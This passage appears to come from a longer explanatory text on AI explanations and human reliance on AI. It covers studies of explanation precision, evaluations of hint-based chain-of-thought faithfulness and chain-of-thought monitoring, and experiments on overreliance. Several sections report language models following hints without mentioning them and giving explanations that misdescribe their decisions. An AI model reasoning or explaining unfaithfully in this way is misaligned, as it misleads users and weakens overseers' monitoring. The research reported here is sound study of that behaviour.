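If researchers write ten related questions, the explanation might support a prediction for eight of them. If the model answers six of those eight as predicted, the explanation's precision is 75%. The other two questions don't count because the explanation gives no reason to expect a particular answer to them, as when the explanation is about pork and the question is about parking.

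On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, precision was 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Chen and colleagues consider this low, since random guessing would be right about half the time. They found no clear difference in precision between chains of thought and explanations written after the answer, though they had expected chains of thought to be more precise.

They also asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was, meaning how correct and coherent it seemed. These ratings had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.02). Companies often train language models on people's ratings of their output, and this result suggests that such training could make explanations more appealing without making them a better guide to the model.

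### How much does the explanation add?

Precision doesn't show how well readers would have predicted without the explanation. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) therefore had people predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. The explanations made the predictions more accurate, though seeing each question a second time may have helped a little by itself.

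Hong and Roth gave two language models the same task. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15, because the stronger model already predicted fairly well without them. The gain also depended on how the researchers altered the original question, so a single figure for it would be misleading.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a much larger test with 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model judged cases such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a real case that differed in one or two features, such as the patient's age. Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

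normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, for instance, it adds 6 of the 20 points available, a normalised gain of 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. The results were similar when the predictors saw chains of thought instead of explanations written for users.

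A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answers, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's account of itself contains some information that an outsider couldn't work out from its answers.

But between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to continue, and its explanation was that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although a reader relying on that explanation would have predicted that it would continue.

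Unlike that example, most of the misleading explanations did not look like hidden bias. When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were about 40% more common if the two cases differed in education, but no more common if they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues think models mainly have trouble describing how they use the features that matter most to the task.

All the predictors in this experiment were language models, and people might gain more or less than they did from the same text. But Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's predictions agreed with people's about as well as people agreed with each other, so language models can be a reasonable substitute for people in some tasks.

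Another way to test a model is to ask it what would change its answer. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models edited a text to try to change their own decision about it. Larger models succeeded more often. One style of prompt led to smaller edits, closer to the evidence people would have picked, but these edits were less faithful. As with Chen and colleagues' plausibility ratings, the explanations that looked better to people did not describe the model better.

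### Do models mention the hints they use?

Researchers can test for omissions in a model's chain of thought by planting an influence on its answer. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to one of the answers. Some hints were direct, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Others were less direct, such as a black square beside the right option in every worked example, or code that seemed to reveal how the answer would be marked. If a model switched to the hinted option far more often than chance would explain, the hint must have influenced it. Another language model then read the chains of thought and judged that they often left out the model's reliance on the hint.

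Anthropic later reported that its newer models rarely used such hints, which made the test uninformative. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, disputes this. It describes an informal repeat of the test on 30 models, most of them newer. All 30 still followed some wrong hints, though the newer Claude models did so less often than the older ones.

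All 30 models were also more likely to acknowledge a hint when it was wrong than when it was right, by a median of 34 percentage points. Some of this gap is an artefact, because a model given a right hint may reach the answer through sound reasoning without needing the hint. Excluding questions that a model sometimes got right without help reduced the median gap to 19 points.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reports that an earlier study by Cornish and Rogers found an even larger difference. They gave 445 logic puzzles to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This is mildly good news for people who read chains of thought to catch mistakes, since models seem to mention an influence more often when it misleads them.

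The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on which model judges the chains of thought. An older Claude model found far fewer acknowledgements than a newer one in the same chains of thought, and nobody had a set of correct verdicts to check either model against. The replication also failed to reproduce Anthropic's figures for DeepSeek-R1.

For many recent models, companies release only a summary of the chain of thought. In the repeat, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often, but their summaries rarely mentioned the hints. An ordinary user can't tell whether the hint was missing from the original reasoning or the summary left it out.

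Omissions also occur when no one has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on unaltered, standard test questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and argues for it differently each time. For example, a model might answer yes when asked if one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked if it is shorter. Its arguments could be plausible both times, so a person who saw only one of the answers would have no reason to be suspicious. Reasoning models contradicted themselves in this way less often than other models, but still did so sometimes.

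### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

A chain of thought can also contain steps that had no effect on the answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people could identify which steps had influenced later ones. They determined the right answers by changing the text and measuring the effect. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when participants largely agreed, the majority's answer was right only 42% of the time.

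Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, show why this is so difficult. They interrupted small reasoning models after each step of a maths problem and had them finish it 50 times from that point. They then calculated

importance of a step = share of attempts that reach the original answer after the step − share that reach it before the step.

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem's set-up and should check. This step had no effect on the share. Later, the model wrote an almost identical step, saying that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. This time it found a mistake, and the share rose from about 52% to about 94%, so the step's importance was 0.42.

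Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text. The more capable models did better than a simple baseline, but far worse than the measurement noise would have allowed. A model trained for this task did fairly well when the original answer was wrong, but still poorly when it was right. The text therefore seems to contain only part of the information about which steps mattered, so reading it more carefully would not be enough to identify them reliably.

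A step can score zero and still be useful, however. Suppose a model adds 47 and 38 and writes "7 + 8 = 15, carry the 1". If the researchers interrupt it just before this step, it will almost certainly write the same thing again and reach 85. The step scores close to zero even though the answer depends on it. The measure finds turning points in the reasoning. To learn which text a model needs, researchers have to remove or alter the text. *Lie to Me* describes earlier experiments on Claude models that did this by cutting chains of thought short, inserting mistakes and rewording steps.

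### Why the reasoning is still worth reading

Some methods for keeping AI systems safe depend on people or programs monitoring what a model writes as it reasons. Mayne and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Korbak and others on this approach. Monitoring can work even if chains of thought are incomplete, because a monitor can notice a bad reason without understanding the whole decision. If the bank's model writes that Ana's postcode counts against her, the bank has found a problem, but it can't rule out that the postcode mattered just because the model doesn't mention it.

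A model's written reasoning is probably most informative when the model needs it to perform well. Du and colleagues cite two 2025 studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful in such cases. They also found that chains of thought for harder problems were more likely to contain at least one important step. On easy problems, a model may settle on its answer early and keep writing. A monitor can therefore expect to learn more from a chain of thought about a difficult plan than from one about a simple question.

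*Lie to Me* describes research that separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is how easily an observer can detect what influenced a model. A model's reasoning can look faithful and still be hard to monitor because it omits key factors. How often this happens varies greatly between families of models.

### Reading the explanation or checking the evidence

Most users want to know whether an answer is right, not how the network produced it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied 208 people who used a language model to check facts. Each person saw eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. With each claim, they saw the model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents they could open to read the evidence it had used.

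One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read one of why the model was more or less certain, and the third read an "explanation" that only repeated the verdict and the percentage. Participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

| | Explained verdict | Explained certainty | No real explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
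| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people used right or wrong verdicts, but they made people less likely to open all the evidence, apparently because the explanations were a convenient summary. People who had no real explanation read the documents instead.

People who trusted the system more tended to use the explanations more (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence less (−0.29). These correlations are weak and don't show that reading evidence lowers trust. Distrust may instead have led people to read the evidence, as it did for a participant who wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." Lower trust among people who used the evidence isn't a drawback of showing it, because designers should want people to check doubtful answers.

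The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints this experiment, so its figures on trust come from the same 208 people. The link between trust and following the AI is uncertain. Warren and colleagues report a positive correlation overall (0.43) but a negative one within each of the three groups. These can't both be right, because the groups differed little in trust or behaviour. The negative figures average −0.29, the same as the overall correlation between trust and using evidence, so they may be mislabelled.

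The evidence in this experiment was also unusually easy to reach. Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier question-answering experiment in which people clicked on a source only 22–28% of the time. People there still overrelied less on answers that listed sources, perhaps because the sources looked credible. The researchers in that earlier experiment had checked that the sources were accurate, but nobody does this for an ordinary chatbot user.

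Explanations may be more useful when readers can check them against evidence. Warren and colleagues cite research suggesting that people rely less on wrong answers when inconsistencies in the output are pointed out. Some of their own participants noticed when an explanation didn't match the documents, and took the mismatch as a sign that the AI had misread them. An explanation that misdescribes the network can still help someone catch a wrong answer if the evidence is easy to check.

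### When a language model explains another machine

Language models can also put another machine's policy into words. Zhang and colleagues had one do this using branches of a decision tree that copied the policy. They tested the explanations on 29 people, using a search-and-rescue game in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. One engineer might clear rubble as soon as it finds some, while another explores every room first. The same move can fit either strategy, so seeing it may not be enough to predict the next one.

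Participants predicted the next move before and after reading an explanation. Their odds of being right were about four times as high with the language model's explanations as with none. The explanations worked about as well as ones written by a human expert, though people preferred the expert's.

Participants' odds of being right were about 18 times as high with explanations based on a branch of the tree as with a plain written version of that branch, which suggests that people benefited from having the rules turned into a reason. The odds were also about 14 times as high as with explanations that a language model wrote from only a record of the machine's moves, which suggests that the tree helped too. In a separate check, GPT-4's explanations from such records tended to treat the engineer as clearing rubble as it went. When an exploring engineer made an ambiguous move, the explanations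 based on records never identified its strategy, while those based on the tree did so 90% of the time.

But participants could not reliably spot details that the language model had made up. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation didn't fit the machine's current strategy but liked it anyway because it could have fit a different strategy. The participants were university students, and other readers may be no better at this, so designers shouldn't count on readers to notice false details. The test also measured only whether people could predict the machine's behavior. In the 2025 teaching trial, where people had to learn a skill, explanations written by language models had no clear benefit.

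### More text than anyone can read

Even a faithful account doesn't help people understand a model if nobody has time to read it. The small reasoning models that Du and colleagues studied wrote hundreds of steps for a maths problem, and sometimes more than a thousand. Each step is in plain English, but as with large decision trees, a person could not hold the whole chain in mind at once.

This problem is sharper for code written by language models, because the code is itself the algorithm. A program such as the 59-line Lunar Lander policy does exactly what its text specifies, and a programmer could study it in an afternoon. But language models can write code much faster than people can study it.

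In the LessWrong post, for example, an automated system ran nearly all the experiments on the 30 models. The post's author spent about 28 hours on the project, 22 to 24 of them on the write-up. The author checked the work mainly by reading the system's report for errors and asking several language models, some with access to the code, to do the same. These checks found problems, including an instruction that encouraged the judge to call models unfaithful when it was unsure. The author was about 85% confident in the basic conclusions, and thought automation might have slowed the project because understanding the work less well made it harder to write up.

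Software teams can count how many changes developers merge (add to the product) and how many they later revert (take out again), but these counts don't measure whether developers understand the code. The record of a merge looks the same whether the developer studied every line, ran some automatic tests or glanced at the change. A low revert rate shows that few changes caused trouble that someone noticed and chose to fix by reverting. It doesn't reflect faults that have yet to matter, like the building helper's deadlock before anyone waits for stairs. To measure comprehension, researchers would have to ask developers what the merged code will do with a given input, and what would have to change for it to do something else.

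## What helps people work with a machine they cannot fully understand?

When a machine's rules or code are too long to read, people can still work with it if they can check its answers, know when to doubt them, or learn from experience where it fails. Checks that take little effort have worked well in experiments, but only on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Making people think before they accept an answer reduces overreliance, though in one well-known experiment it did not make their decisions more accurate overall. People can also learn where a machine fails without knowing anything about its algorithm, if its mistakes are fairly common, follow a simple pattern and are discovered quickly.

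### Answers that are easy to check

Suppose a machine says that 8,633 has factors besides 1 and itself. A person could check this by dividing 8,633 by each prime number up to 92. That would take 24 divisions, because the smallest of those factors is 89, the last prime on the list. But if the machine also gives the factors, 89 and 97, the person can confirm the answer by multiplying them, without knowing how the machine found them.

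Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation of a single decision is useful if it lets someone confirm the answer. They think it matters little whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the machine reached that answer. The weights of a large linear model, for example, are faithful but don't show whether its answer is right.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five cases where it did, the person and the AI did better together than either did alone. The other 24 gave no clear evidence that explanations helped teams do this. However, five is a small number, and Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known.

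The same style of explanation can let people check a machine's answer on one task but not on another. A highlighted sentence from a reliable encyclopedia is enough to show where Einstein was born, but highlighted words in a film review are seldom enough to show whether the review is positive.

Many checks work in only one direction. If the machine had given 87 × 97, multiplying would expose the mistake, but 8,633 could still have other factors, so the person would have to look for them. If the machine answers that 8,641 has no factors, no single multiplication can confirm it. Other checks need more than the machine's answer. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits where the task is to find the nearest. A path to the recommended exit doesn't show that the other two are further away, so Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit.

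Even an inaccurate machine can be useful if people can check its answers easily and conclusively. In one example, an AI labels only 10% of pictures correctly, but people can always tell from its explanations whether it is right. A person who labels 80% correctly alone can accept the AI's correct answers and label the rest, for an expected accuracy of 10% + (80% × 90%) = 82%.

### The maze experiments

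In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested whether people over-rely on an AI less when its answers are easier to check. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended the right exit 80% of the time, and people working alone in pilot tests were right 83.5% of the time. Some participants saw only the recommendation, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, which went through a wall whenever the recommendation was wrong.

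The highlighted path reduced how often people followed wrong recommendations in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. This broadly fits the researchers' prediction that an explanation helps only when it saves people enough effort.

The researchers also tried written directions, such as "left, up, right". These contained the same information as the line, but people had to trace them through the maze themselves, and overreliance was no lower than with no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

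People also followed fewer wrong recommendations when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Overreliance therefore seems to be partly a decision about whether checking is worth the effort, and a designer or employer can influence that decision.

The mazes suited this method unusually well because every wrong answer had a visible fault, but a real machine may give a plausible reason for a wrong answer. Easy access to evidence doesn't always solve the problem. In the 2026 fact-checking experiment with a language model, people could open the documents behind each verdict but still used about a third of the wrong verdicts.

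### Making people think first

If people don't check an AI's suggestions, a designer can try to make them. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt snap judgements, and psychologists call such methods cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions of cognitive forcing with a simulated AI. One showed the AI's suggestion only if the person clicked a button. Another asked people to decide before they saw the suggestion and then let them change their decision. The third made people wait 30 seconds for the suggestion.

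The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then choose a replacement that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. The AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. The table shows how participants did at picking the ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
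| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy across all the meals barely changed. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72% to about 67%, which nearly cancelled out the gain on meals where it was wrong. Neither group matched the 75% that the AI would have scored alone.

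Buçinca and colleagues also split participants in half by how much they said they enjoyed mental effort. Among those who enjoyed it more, cognitive forcing raised the share of fully correct answers when the AI was wrong from 2% to 11%. In the other half, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could easily be chance. The researchers worry that cognitive forcing could widen the gap between the two groups, since people who enjoyed mental effort already did better on the task. The evidence is mixed, because both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient (21 and 17 percentage points).

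People found the systems with cognitive forcing more complex. On average, they trusted these systems slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but neither difference was significant. Among people who enjoyed mental effort, who seem to have benefited most, both ratings fell significantly. People who liked and trusted a system less tended to do better when the AI was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only for the few decisions where it is likely to help. To do that, the system would need to predict when its own answer might be wrong.

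### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposed a larger change, in which systems give evidence for and against the options a person is considering, often without recommending any of them. Most systems instead recommend an answer and then justify it. With Miller's approach, a doctor who suspects pneumonia would see which findings support that diagnosis and which count against it, and could then ask about bronchitis. Without a recommendation, she would have to weigh the evidence herself.

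Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a system of this type using a measure called weight of evidence. In its usual form, the weight of a finding is

log₂ (how common the finding is if the hypothesis is true ÷ how common it is if the hypothesis is false).

Suppose 60% of a clinic's patients with pneumonia have a high fever, compared with 15% of its other patients. The ratio is 4, so a high fever has a weight of +2 in favour of pneumonia. If 20% of patients with pneumonia have a normal chest sound, compared with 80% of the others, a normal chest sound has a weight of −2. For a patient with both, the findings cancel out, as long as neither makes the other more or less likely.

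In Le and colleagues' experiments, this evidence led people to make more accurate decisions than a recommendation or an explanation alone, and to rely on the machine less. They were slightly more likely to underuse good advice than people who saw a recommendation. The meal experiment, by contrast, found no gain in overall accuracy.

According to *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, however, weighing evidence takes more mental effort and people may prefer a simple recommendation, but the effort is worthwhile when the stakes are fairly high and people have time to explore the options. Miller accepts that recommendations may work better when an organisation has to make decisions on a large scale. The evidence can also be wrong, as it would have been with the pneumonia model's rule about asthma.

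### Confidence scores and unfamiliar cases

Another way to direct people's attention is to show a confidence score with each of the machine's answers. This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning they match how often the machine is right. For example, a machine should correctly read 90% of the scans on which it is 90% confident. If it reads only 70% of them correctly, it is overconfident, and a person who believes the scores will follow it too often.

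Suppose a machine reads 1,000 scans. It is 95% confident about 600 of them and 60% confident about the other 400, and its scores are calibrated. It will get about 570 + 240 = 810 right. A radiologist who is right 80% of the time on both kinds of scan would get 800 right alone. If she follows the machine when it is 95% confident and judges the other 400 scans herself, the total rises to 570 + 320 = 890.

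The gain depends on the radiologist and the machine having different weaknesses. If the radiologist also gets only 60% of the difficult scans right, the total falls back to 810. The machine's scores also have to vary. If it gave every scan a score of 81% and got 81% right, it would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could tell from its scores which scans to check.

Calibration can break down on unfamiliar cases. In *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020) distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the case itself, as when a picture of a familiar vehicle lacks the details needed to identify it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, as when the machine's training data did not include the vehicle's camouflage pattern.

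An ordinary image classifier trained to recognize two types of vehicle gives them confidence scores that add up to 100%, so it may score one at 95% even when the picture shows something unlike anything in its training data. To warn users, it needs a separate estimate of how different the picture is from that data. Tomsett and colleagues describe several ways to make such estimates, but in 2020 they considered the problem unsolved. They also note that an explanation of the classifier's output in such a case may be meaningless. Their paper illustrates the idea with an invented military scenario and doesn't test it on people.

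Confidence scores have been disappointing in tests. In the meal experiment, people who saw the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure, along with the usual explanation, did no better than people who saw only the explanation. The 2024 meta-analysis also found no significant benefit from showing confidence. To use a score well, people have to compare it with their own chance of being right, which they often misjudge.

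### Deciding who does what

People can also decide in advance which cases to leave to the machine. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera that sets its own exposure. It usually does this well, but experienced photographers set the exposure themselves in snow because they know the camera makes mistakes there. They don't have to inspect each setting or understand how the camera calculates it.

This suggests judging reliance by whether people followed whoever was more likely to be right, given what they knew at the time, as Fok and Weld propose. Under the switching and resisting rates, it is an error to follow any advice that turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld object that nobody can meet this standard when luck affects the outcome. Suppose two loan applications are identical and a machine predicts that both borrowers will repay, but only one does. Under these rates, a bank that followed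 the advice both times relied on it appropriately once and inappropriately once, although it could not tell the cases apart.

That standard is fairer but harder to apply, because someone has to know how reliable the person and the machine are on each kind of case. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers test their systems on different groups of cases and tell users the results. Users could act on this information straight away, but it would not cover weaknesses that the developers missed.

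### Learning where a machine fails

Without such descriptions, people have to learn from experience. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied this with a game about a factory line. An AI called Marvin judged whether each object was defective, and participants either accepted its answer or pressed a button to get the correct one. They earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for pressing the button.

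Accepting an answer makes money on average only if Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right, because accepting a right answer earns 4 cents and accepting a wrong one loses 16 cents. If Marvin is right about 80 objects out of 100, a person who always accepts its answers earns nothing, while a person who knows exactly which 20 it gets wrong earns $3.20. Participants could not judge the objects themselves, so they could do well only by learning where Marvin failed.

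Participants did learn, and their average earnings moved closer to the best possible over many rounds. In one participant's game, Marvin failed on small circles. The participant first learned to reject its answers about small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. The participant realised that colour didn't matter only after several more mistakes.

People earned more when Marvin's failures fitted a single description, such as red squares, than when they fitted two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when the objects had more features to consider. It also helped if Marvin failed consistently. If it fails on every small circle, a person can always reject its answer, but if it sometimes gets small circles right, the pattern is harder to notice. Each version of the game had only 25 participants, and Bansal and colleagues left out the lowest-scoring quarter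 to remove careless players, though some of the people left out may have been trying hard and failing to learn.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a similar experiment with a battle game, in which researchers deliberately gave AIs flaws. One AI stopped attacking if it had an odd number of marines and there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map. People who understood this flaw could draw enemies away from that corner and choose when to use the AI. Those with better mental models got better results, though this may be because good players spotted the flaws faster. The researchers suggest that a simpler, more consistent AI could make a better teammate than a more capable one.

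Most machines don't fail in such predictable ways. Tomsett and colleagues note that when a system handles complex data, such as images, its mistakes may have no obvious pattern. Soldiers in a newly formed coalition might also have to use several unfamiliar systems without time to learn how any of them fails.

### When an update moves the mistakes

An update that makes a machine more accurate can mislead someone who has learned its weak spots. Suppose a machine called Marvin judges 80 out of 100 objects correctly and fails on all 20 small circles. A person who knows this rejects its answers about small circles, accepts the rest, and earns $3.20. An update then raises Marvin's accuracy to 90%, but its ten mistakes are now on large squares, which it used to judge correctly. If the person keeps following the old rule, the 70 right answers they accept earn $2.80 and the ten wrong ones cost $1.60,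 so their total falls to $1.20.

If the ten remaining mistakes had all been on small circles, the person would still have earned $3.20 without learning anything new. Developers can aim for this kind of compatibility when they train an update. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* reports experiments with the same game in which an update after 75 rounds broke the pattern people had learned, and the team's performance fell. It also reports that developers can sometimes make an update more compatible with little loss of accuracy. When the loss would be too great, they have to help users understand what has changed.

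### Robots that show where they are going

People who share a workspace with a robot often need to know its goal before it gets there. In 2013, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa distinguished predictable motion, which is what people expect if they already know the goal, from legible motion, which helps people who don't know the goal work it out early.

Suppose two cups stand side by side and a robot reaches for the left one. The most direct path is predictable, but for most of the way the robot could be reaching for either cup. If it swings its arm out to the left first, a person can tell sooner which cup it is reaching for and take the other. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) explains that robots usually plan short, efficient paths, while legible paths tend to exaggerate the movement towards the goal.

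According to *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving* (2020), a later experiment found that people and robots worked together more fluently with legible motion than with predictable motion. But *Visual Proactivity* (2026) cites research in which motion became harder to read in cluttered places. If there are ten cups on a table, a robot's swing to the left might still leave five it could be reaching for. Lights, text or sound may work better in such places, and *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) compares these with expressive body movement.

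Legible motion shows a person the robot's current goal but not its policy, much like the status phrases that helped slower builders in Minecraft. It also doesn't show whether the goal is a good one, because a robot's motion can be just as legible when it reaches for the wrong cup.

### Rare mistakes and answers nobody can check

People can use any of these methods without understanding the machine's algorithm, whereas someone who edits a teammate's rules has to understand at least some of them. But several of the methods require knowledge of the task. A person can check a path through a maze only if they know that it mustn't cross a wall, and can weigh evidence about pneumonia only with some medical knowledge. People need less of this knowledge to use confidence scores or patterns of failure they have learned, as Marvin's partners showed.

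Most of the methods become less useful when mistakes are rare or when nobody can tell whether an answer was right:

| Method | When mistakes are rare | When nobody can check the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap checks | Work if people keep checking | Fail |
| Thinking first | Delays many correct decisions to catch few mistakes | Helps only if people's own judgement is good |
| Evidence for and against | Takes effort even when a recommendation would have been right | Can inform a judgement but not confirm it |
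| Confidence scores | Need many cases to test | Nobody can test them |
| Learning from experience | Offers few mistakes to learn from | Fails |

A person who handles 20 cases a day with a machine that is wrong in 1% of them will see one mistake every five days on average. Seeing five mistakes would take about five weeks of work, and five may still be too few to reveal a pattern. Testing a claim of 99% confidence is also slow, because a machine that is really wrong 3% of the time has about a one in five chance of making no more than one mistake in 100 cases. The maze and meal experiments used AIs that were wrong 20% and 25% of the time, so they are weak evidence of how carefully people would check a machine that almost never fails.

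People can sometimes check a machine's prediction later, even if they could not check it when it was made. A bank eventually finds out whether a borrower repays, so it can test its model's confidence scores and look for patterns in the mistakes. But it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Courts have the same problem with predictions of reoffending, because they cannot observe what the people they detained would have done if released.
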